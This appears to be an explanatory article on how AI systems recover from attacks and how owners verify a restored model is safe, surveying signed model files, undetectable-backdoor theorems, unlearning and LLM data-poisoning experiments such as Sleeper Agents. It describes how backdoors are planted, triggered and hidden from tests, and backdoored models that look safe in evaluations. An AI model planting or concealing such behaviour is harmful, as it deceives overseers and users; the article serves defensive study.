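# Resilience of AI Systems and the Verification of Safe Recovery

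## What it means for an AI system to recover

Resilience is an AI system's ability to keep essential functions running through an attack or failure, degrade safely, and return to normal. Recovery is the process of restoring the system after an attack, a component failure, or the loss of something it needs, such as a data centre, a network or the company that supplies its model. Most of the vocabulary comes from older branches of engineering that deal with crashed computers and failed disks, but machine learning makes a restored system harder to check. A programmer who restores a payroll program can read its code to see what it will do, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training, which nobody can read as rules. A restored network may answer normally and pass its usual tests while still carrying the damage that made restoration necessary.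 Recovery therefore also requires *recovery verification*, which means checking that the restored system is the intended one, is free of the corruption, and behaves safely.

AI systems may also need to recover from events other than attacks. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered more than 400 people to discuss how to manage AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use in place of AI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).) An *incident record* is a written account of a failure or attack, covering its cause, effects, timing and repair.

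### Resilience, robustness and security

The usual reference for these terms is NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. There, an AI system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can maintain its functions and structure in the face of change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A few lines later, NIST defines resilience more briefly as the ability "to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". These definitions are not quite the same. A hospital triage tool that permanently falls back to a simple scoring rule after an attack has degraded gracefully but has not returned to normal function. The definition at the start of this section requires a system to do both.

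In the same chapter, robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unanticipated uses. Much of resilience, by contrast, concerns what happens after performance drops. Security means keeping a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. NIST treats security as the wider term, which includes resilience and adds measures to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. This is awkward because a flood in a data centre tests resilience without any attacker. For example, a model that reads X-rays is robust if it still reads them well when the hospital buys a new scanner, and secure if an intruder cannot alter it. It is resilient if, after an intruder has altered it, patients still get their diagnoses and the hospital restores a sound model. NIST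 is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

Some researchers ask for more than a return to normal. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) call for systems that anticipate disruption, maintain critical functions under attack, recover efficiently and then learn from what happened, because, they argue, perfect security is neither achievable nor affordable. In the position paper *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish resistance to known threats from resilience to unforeseen ones. Their proposed "reset-and-recover" mechanism halts a system that has crossed a safety limit, revises the limit to account for the new threat, and builds a new verifiable checkpoint from the components that people still trust.

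The disagreement matters in practice because restoring a system exactly to its old state also restores the old weakness. If an attacker came in through a flawed software library, restoring last week's copy brings back the flaw. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) therefore list removing the root cause as a separate step in their draft guide to AI security for NIST, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. This step includes clearing out poisoned training data, patching vulnerable AI libraries and revoking the attacker's access.

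### What a system depends on

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model to plan and carry out tasks. Li and Zhu divide it into a reasoning core (the language model), a persistent memory, tools, the people who direct and correct it, and the environment in which it acts. Megas and colleagues add prompts, training data and the supply chain to the things that need protection. Including the machines, the passwords and the human fallback, there are nine dependencies. Each can be lost outright or corrupted, meaning that it still functions, but incorrectly.

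| Dependency | Corruption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | An intruder or a faulty chip alters them, or bad training data distorts them | Deletion, ransomware, a provider retiring the model |
| Training data | Someone inserts harmful examples | Deletion, or no record of which version trained which model |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Planted text that the system later treats as fact or as an order | A wiped database, a broken search index |
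| Instructions and settings | A malicious or mistaken edit to the standing prompt or a safety filter | An overwritten file with no earlier copy |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | Theft, after which an attacker can act as the system | Expiry or revocation |
| Tools (programs the system calls) | A compromised update, false results | An outage, a changed interface |
| Computing hardware | Silent faults that change results without a crash | Power cuts, fire, broken network links |
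| Outside provider | A breach at the provider, an unannounced change of model | An outage, bankruptcy, a closed account |
| Staff who can do the work by hand | A habit of approving wrong outputs | Departures, skills that fade without practice |

*Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in training data, or in the memory or documents a system reads. It can create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a request. Operators tend to notice a loss quickly because requests fail, but corruption can go unnoticed for weeks. A model with a backdoor may behave normally until the trigger appears.

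Restoring a backup cannot undo the effects of some attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy prepared for NIST, covers evasion and privacy breaches as well as data poisoning. Evasion means crafting an input that an otherwise sound model misreads. The attack doesn't change the model, so a recent backup has the same weakness. A backup also can't make leaked records or a stolen password secret again. The owner has to issue a new password, and a careless restoration of old settings can put the stolen one back into use.

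The dependencies also interact. An agent with clean weights and a poisoned memory will read the planted text again at its next task, and retraining a model on the same poisoned data can give it the same backdoor. Repairing one part is therefore little evidence that the system has recovered until someone has checked the parts that feed it.

### Ways back

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state from which it can later resume. Engineers save checkpoints throughout a long training run so that they lose hours of computation in a crash instead of weeks. A checkpoint of an agent might include the agent's memory, working files and position in a task. *Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier checkpoint. It restores only what the checkpoint saved, so an agent may have no record of an email it sent, even though the recipient still has the email.

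*Failover* is switching to a substitute component or provider when the first one fails. *Graceful degradation* is continuing with reduced but safe function instead of stopping or failing unpredictably. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant loses its model provider. With failover, requests go to another company's model, perhaps within seconds. With graceful degradation, fixed rules sort the claims and clerks decide them. Failover preserves more of the service, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so safety tests on the original model do not carry over.

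The work a repair takes depends on the attack, the type of model and the severity of the damage. Megas and colleagues write that in the simplest cases, recovery means restoring data from a backup, updating software or changing credentials. Harder cases call for returning to an older version of the software, and the hardest may require completely retraining the model. Retraining can be very expensive, which explains the interest in *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used.

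Rollback is worth doing only if there is a *known-good state* to return to, a saved version of the system for which there is evidence that it predates or escaped the corruption. To have that evidence, the owners need to know when the corruption entered and which data went into each version of the model, so Megas and colleagues want incident teams to have the dataset version, training date and training settings on file. They also recommend regularly testing backups and previous models for concept drift, the gradual mismatch between what a model learned and a world that has since changed. An old copy can be free of corruption but no longer fit for use. Owners can check for this before an incident with a *recovery drill*, a rehearsal in which someone deliberately removes or restores a component and measures the result.

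### Time down and work lost

Engineers express how dependably a service stays up as its *availability*, the long-run share of time in which it works:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

Here, mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average working time from one repair to the next failure, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average length of an outage. A service that runs for 720 hours (30 days) between failures and takes 4 hours to repair has an availability of 720/724, or 99.4%. Cutting the repair time to 2 hours raises that to 99.7%. Doubling the time between failures would have the same effect, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, but for some systems faster repair is cheaper.

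A system becomes less reliable as it depends on more parts. If it stops whenever any one of eight parts stops, and each part independently works 99.9% of the time, the system works 0.999⁸ of the time, or about 99.2%. That is about 70 hours of outage a year, compared with 9 for a single part. A backup reduces downtime. Two providers that are each down 1% of the time are both down only 0.01% of the time, but this assumes that they fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several components meant to back each other up. If both providers rent the same cloud data centre, and its failures account for half of each provider's downtime, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, fifty times the figure for independent providers.

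Availability also measures nothing except time. A poisoned service that gives wrong answers around the clock scores 100%.

Organisations set two limits in advance for a single incident. The *recovery time objective* is the longest outage they will accept. The *recovery point objective* is the largest loss of recent data or work they will accept, measured in time. Suppose a service fails at 10:00 and returns at 14:00, and its newest backup is from 02:00 that morning. The outage lasts 4 hours, and the 8 hours of work done between the backup and the failure are lost. A firm that had set limits of 6 hours of outage and 12 hours of lost work would have met both.

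Now suppose that the corruption entered three days earlier, at 10:00 on Monday, and nobody noticed until the service failed. The nightly backups from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all contain the corruption, so the latest clean copy dates from 02:00 on Monday and the loss grows from 8 hours to 80. A firm that keeps only its last three nightly copies has no clean one left. More frequent backups would barely help. Even with hourly copies, the firm would lose about 72 hours of work, because the corruption went undetected for three days. Earlier detection would reduce the loss, as would records good enough to identify the sound work from those three days and restore it.

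The outage would probably last longer too, because someone has to work out when the corruption began before choosing a backup. A hurried team might skip that step, restore Thursday's backup and have the service running by 14:00. The team would appear to have met both objectives, but it would also have restored the corruption.

### Three claims in the word "recovered"

A team could report in good faith that an AI system had recovered and mean that the service was running again, that the restored files matched the saved ones, or that the saved files were safe.

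Engineers can check within seconds that a service is running again by sending a request and looking at the reply. To check that files match, they compare hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and with a well-designed method any change to the file, even to one digit of one weight, will almost certainly produce a different string. The comparison is quick and very reliable, provided that the reference hash was stored where the attacker could not reach it. However, it does not show whether the model is safe, because if the model was already poisoned when the reference hash was computed, an exact copy of it will still match.

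Judging whether the saved files were safe requires knowing their history and testing how the model behaves. The history includes when the copy was made, when the attack happened, which people and programs could write to the storage, and what data was used to build the model. Tests cover a tiny share of the inputs a model could receive, so they can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, and how far any test could rule one out is partly a mathematical question. For AI systems that defend computer networks, Megas and colleagues recommend looking for residual poisoning in restored models and training data, and separately confirming that accuracy and false alarms are at their expected levels, before anyone declares normal operation. Separate checks are sensible because a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged.

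Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A service may have clean files that match their hashes but be unable to run because its access key has expired. After a failover, a service can run without any restored files, using a substitute model whose history its user may be unable to inspect.

Different kinds of evidence support different claims about recovery. Mathematical proofs can set limits on what any test or repair could achieve, but their assumptions may not fit a real system. Experiments on models and agents come closest to checking whether a restored system is safe, because the researchers planted the corruption themselves and know what to look for, though a real attacker may have done something else. Operating data from computing clusters, vehicles and small devices, and outage records from AI services, provide failure rates and repair times, so they mainly show whether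 a service ran again. Studies of people and firms that lost an AI tool can measure how much the loss harmed them and how well they managed without it. A case report can follow one recovery closely, often in the affected organisation's own words. Incident databases cover many more events in less detail and miss unreported ones. Surveys and audits can establish how many organisations have a recovery plan and how many say they have rehearsed it, which is weaker evidence than the measured result of a drill.

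## What can be proved about a restored model

The easiest thing to prove about a restored model is that its files are identical to those saved earlier. Comparing hashes proves this only if no intruder could have replaced the reference hash. A *digital signature* makes such a replacement detectable. The model's publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature without the private key would take an impractical amount of computation.

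### Signed model files

A model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how signing software computes a hash for every file, including the metadata, and lists the hashes and file paths in a manifest, which the publisher signs. If a listed file changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and changing the manifest invalidates the signature.

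Shared tools for signing models are recent. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full release of one in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and contributors to its specification came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies (OpenSSF, 2025). The tool works with models of any format and size, and publishers can sign with their own keys, with a self-signed certificate or through Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the person checking a model specifies whose signature they expect and which login provider vouches for that identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, but signatures protect only the users who check them.

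Like a matching hash, a valid signature does not show that the model was clean to begin with. Signing helps only against tampering that happens afterwards, and this limit applies to model and dataset poisoning, which Red Hat lists among the attacks that signing helps to prevent. Someone who steals the private key can sign a malicious model, and an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

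Signatures help most in recovery when they come with a trustworthy date. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, so an owner can show that a file existed in its present form before the intrusion began. This is good evidence of a known-good state if the owner has dated the intrusion correctly.

### What a clean run of tests can show

To find out whether the signed model was clean in the first place, the owner can test it. Suppose that *n* tests, drawn independently from the kind of requests the model receives in use, produce no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

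$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a restored model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day. To bound the rate at one in a million, the owner would need about three million tests without a failure.

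The bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger unlike them. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of ten random lowercase letters, out of about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) possible strings. Even if every test ended in ten random letters, the chance that 3,000 tests included the trigger would be about 1 in 47 billion. A clean model and a backdoored one would pass the tests with practically the same probability, so a pass gives no reason to believe that the model is clean. The 0.1% bound remains correct because the backdoored model almost never fails on ordinary requests, even though it fails on every request that contains the trigger.

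### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Besides sending random requests, an owner who has the weights can run programs that look for backdoors. Some look for odd statistical patterns in the weights, and others search for a small change that pushes many different inputs to the same answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that for some models no such program can find the backdoor in a reasonable time. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The bank measures accuracy on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

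Formally, an honest training procedure returns a classifier, while a dishonest one also returns a key that lets the attacker change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the honest classifier from the dishonest one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

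*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes two strengths of the guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, while *white-box* access also provides every weight and the training data. A backdoor that stays hidden from a white-box auditor also stays hidden from a black-box one.

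Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier by adding a signature check. The altered model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature on another part and, if it is, returns the attacker's answer instead of the normal one. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that an auditor with the weights could find the signature-checking circuit.

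Retraining such a model a little may not help either. The 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard training method, changes none of its weights.

The white-box constructions cover far fewer models. One uses random Fourier features, a method that trains only the output layer of a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret vector to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the decision. For an auditor, distinguishing these weights from honest ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which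 cryptographers also use to build encryption. The second construction, for another kind of random one-layer network, relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, which here means detecting that noisy data vary slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

These proofs hold only if the underlying problem has no efficient solution. The lattice-based backdoor is also less useful to an attacker than it appears. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the attacker's own.

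The definition also applies only to an auditor who has no trusted copy to compare against. An owner who signed a clean model before a break-in can detect any change to the weights by checking the hash, without having to recognise a backdoor. The theorem matters when the attacker had access before the owner made the first trusted copy, or when the model came from a supplier whom the owner has no reason to trust.

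### Deep networks and language models

Researchers have since extended the white-box result to deeper networks, but each extension adds a restriction or relies on a disputed assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Unlike the usual trigger, their secret vector substantially changes the input it is added to but leaves the output almost the same. An attacker might use it to make a dangerous item look harmless to a screening system. Honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart, at most roughly √(*m*/*n*) if the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*.

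In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a sparse pattern to some of the weights of ordinary, already trained image classifiers and hide it under random noise, so that finding it is as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. The backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, so an owner who had recorded the original accuracy might notice the larger drops. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the original, not the original itself. Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce such a noisy model. Their own attack strengthens directions a classifier has already learned for telling two classes apart, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

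For language models, the main white-box result is older and entirely theoretical. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) describe how to convert a language model into a circuit of logical operations, add a second, malicious model that a hidden code in the prompt switches on, and then scramble the whole circuit. They suggest that a pattern of deliberate typing errors could carry the code. The scrambling method, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, ensures that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. The proof assumes that this method exists, that codes can be reliably hidden in text, and that honest developers scramble their models before release. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical.

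A newer result on language models favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. It proves that an attacker cannot use this method to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers that is too hard for anyone else to learn. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure.

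Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

Investigators might be able to use this after an incident, if they have the weights and enough examples of triggered requests. They can't use it to detect a backdoor that nobody has used yet. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers in training, which is how the undetectable backdoors described above work.

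### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo a large *n* but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 fresh values of *u* and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right at least about 99% of the time, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when given it directly.

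The same method works for a model whose true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for an input *x\**, the defender picks two other points on a line through *x\**. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over the whole range of possible inputs. The defender queries the model at both points and extends the line through the two answers to *x\**, then repeats this many times and takes the median. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answers at and near *x\**, but the defender never queries the model there. The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features.

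However, extrapolation magnifies errors. With *n* features, the basic theorem requires a model whose error on nearly all inputs is 20*n* times smaller than the error guaranteed for the final answer. To price a house to within £10,000 from 100 features, the defender would need a model accurate to within £5 for nearly all houses. For polynomials of degree *d*, the defender uses *d* + 1 points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor on the order of (*nd*²)ᵈ.

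For one family of functions with yes/no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce a whole clean model instead of one clean answer at a time. Any function with yes/no inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an odd number of inputs in some group are "yes". The method applies when every weight is either zero or fairly large, as in shallow decision trees. An accurate model must then put substantial weight on the same parities as the true function, whether or not it has a backdoor. A known algorithm finds those parities by querying the model, and the defender estimates their weights afresh from clean data, so the new model no longer depends on the attacker's choices.

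All these methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of samples. They also require the true relationship between inputs and answers to belong to the right family, which the defender generally has to assume. The theorems further require inputs spread evenly over their range. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the methods extend to broader families that are common in real data. The results therefore don't apply to a restored language model, for which the evidence about removal has to come from experiments.

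A defender could also leave the backdoor in place and try to detect the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then changes the function's output on that trigger while changing it on at most a small fraction of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which. One strategy is to predict the answer from the model's answers to other random inputs, which the backdoor rarely affects, and to reject the input if the model's answer differs from the prediction.

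With unlimited computing power, the defence works whenever the altered fraction is small enough relative to the complexity of the functions involved. An efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence covers every function that a circuit of polynomial size can compute, a class that includes large neural networks. This limit holds even though the trigger is random, which favours the defender because a real attacker would choose it.

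### Removing the influence of bad data

If the owner knows which training data were poisoned, they can repair the model more directly by removing the influence of those data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines *exact unlearning* as producing a model with the same probability distribution as one trained without those data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data usually end with different weights. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data automatically satisfies the definition, but it requires repeating the full training process.

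*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to remove a training example with less retraining. The method divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote. Within a shard, training adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To remove an example, the owner returns one model to the checkpoint just before that example's slice and retrains it from there. With 20 equal shards, this requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data.

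Poisoning can eliminate most of the saving in retraining. Ten bad examples scattered at random across 20 shards would affect about eight of them, and 100 would affect nearly all. Each model also learns from less data than a single model trained on the full dataset would, which can reduce accuracy.

*Certified removal*, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, accepts a small, measured difference from retraining. Let *A* be the training algorithm, *D* the data, *x* the example to remove, and *M* the removal procedure. The removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set *T* of possible models,

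$$\Pr[M(A(D), D, x) \in T] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in T] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. For recovery, *T* could be the set of all models with a particular backdoor. If retraining without the bad example would produce such a model 1% of the time, then removal with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 produces one at most about 1.1% of the time.

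Guo and colleagues show how to remove a training example's influence from a linear classifier with a provable guarantee. They estimate how far the example shifted the weights, undo that shift in one step, and use random noise added during training to mask the small remaining error. These errors build up over repeated removals until the owner has to retrain. The method can also be applied to the linear final layer of a deep network, but the guarantee doesn't cover the layers below, where a backdoor could remain.

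All three approaches depend on the owner's list of bad data. If the owner misses some poisoned examples, those examples stay in the "remaining" data, and the restored model will have learned from them even if the method works perfectly.

Outsiders face a further problem because they may receive only the final weights and the owner's word that the unlearning took place. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that the weights cannot show whether it did, because different datasets can produce the same model. For example, a toy model that stores only the average of its training data will store 4 whether it was trained on 2, 4 and 6 or only on 2 and 6, so nobody can tell from the stored number whether the owner removed 4 from the training data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim an owner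 can make is to have used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. The 2025 paper also calls comparison with a retrained model generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical check on outputs instead. Like any other test, though, an output check can miss a backdoor if it never includes the trigger.

An auditor needs a trustworthy record of how the owner trained the model, including the data, code and settings. Even that may not be enough, because the white-box attack of 2022 leaves the data and the algorithm intact and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. They also say that proving a whole training run correct would take the trainer considerably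 more work than the training itself.

Signatures could make parts of such a record hard to forge. Google (2025) plans to extend signing from models to datasets, and later to tamper-proof metadata, which it says could automate much of the response to a compromise. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements that links training data to each output of a model. Sharif notes that two existing formats for documenting a model's origins, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification. A signed history would show which saved models had learned from a poisoned batch of data, but only once someone had identified the batch by other means.

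## Experiments on repairing poisoned models

The poisoned batch that an owner has to find can be a tiny part of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The researchers came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

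### How little poison is enough

The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. Larger models received more clean text, roughly in proportion to their size. A successful backdoor would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

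To test whether the backdoor worked, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* (unpredictability) of the text it wrote. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size trained on data with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 documents did not reliably backdoor any of them. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

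Such a small number makes a poisoned model harder to repair. The owner of the largest model would have to find 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens of text. Training on 20 separate shards would save little retraining, because 250 documents scattered at random would almost certainly reach every shard.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic explains that the team chose it because they could measure it during the main training run, whereas a backdoor that produces vulnerable code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training. It is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for larger models, or for behaviours such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. A smaller experiment in the paper partly fills this gap. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to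 comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the safety training that normally follows, so the study is good evidence about how easily backdoors can be planted but much weaker evidence about how hard they are to remove.

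### Retraining from clean data

Retraining from scratch is the benchmark for every other repair, but an owner may find only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested this case on image classifiers. Even full retraining worked poorly when the owner had identified 80% or less of the poisoned data, including in tests where only 1% of the training set was poisoned. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the trigger from the poison that remains.

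The 250-document result suggests how thorough the search for poisoned documents would have to be for a language model. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and investigators found 750, the remaining 250 would still be enough to backdoor any model in that study. The investigators would have to find 90% of the documents to leave only 100, which was too few to backdoor the models.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* found one exception among the existing methods, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter much more to the identified bad examples than to the rest of the data. SSD could remove a trigger even when only some of the examples that taught it to the model had been identified. It did not help when the corruption was a mix-up of the labels of two classes. Schoepf and Foster's refinement of SSD cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These experiments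 used small image models, and the researchers had planted the triggers themselves, so they could check directly whether each trigger still worked.

### Fine-tuning on good examples

A repair that takes less computation is *fine-tuning*, which means training the damaged model a little further, here on good examples. The best-known evidence against relying on it is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which researchers trained language models to have backdoors and then gave them standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even adversarial training, in which a model is trained on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely,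 so it looked safe in evaluations but kept the backdoor. The researchers could detect this because they knew the triggers, but an owner who didn't know them would have seen only that the model's behaviour was improving.

Later experiments suggest that further training can weaken a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, started near 100% and declined gradually. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been distributed in training, but the researchers drew no general rule from only three cases. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this decline, so can't tell when to stop training.

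If the owner does know the trigger, fine-tuning works much faster. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, inserted the trigger into ordinary text and trained the model to carry on as if it were not there. They needed only 20 training steps, with the trigger in 1% of the examples. In a comparison run, 20 steps on text without the trigger had no effect. This is consistent with the slow decline in Pythia, because 20 steps gives a backdoor very little time to fade.

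### Unlearning the identified examples

When investigators know which examples were bad but retraining is too expensive, they can try approximate unlearning. These methods are meant to match the result of retraining with much less computation, usually without a mathematical guarantee. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

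No method matched retraining across all the attacks. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same method typically failed against targeted poisoning, which makes a model misclassify a few chosen inputs, even though the model's overall accuracy stayed competitive. *Gradient ascent*, which runs training in reverse on the bad examples, reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. It lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance in the test with 1,250 poisoned images.

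The usual check on unlearning would have missed many of these failures. It asks whether an outsider can tell, from how well the model predicts an example, that the example was in its training data. Most of the methods did well on this check. Pawelczyk and colleagues then tried a more sensitive one. They added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples, kept a record of the noise, and told each method to unlearn those examples. For each example *z*, they calculated

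$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_z\rVert}$$

where ξ is the noise added to that example, ε is its standard deviation, and *g* is the direction in which changing the original, noise-free example would most increase the model's error. If the model retains nothing of the noise, these scores average about zero. A clearly positive average means that the examples still influence the model. After unlearning, the scores showed traces that the usual check had missed.

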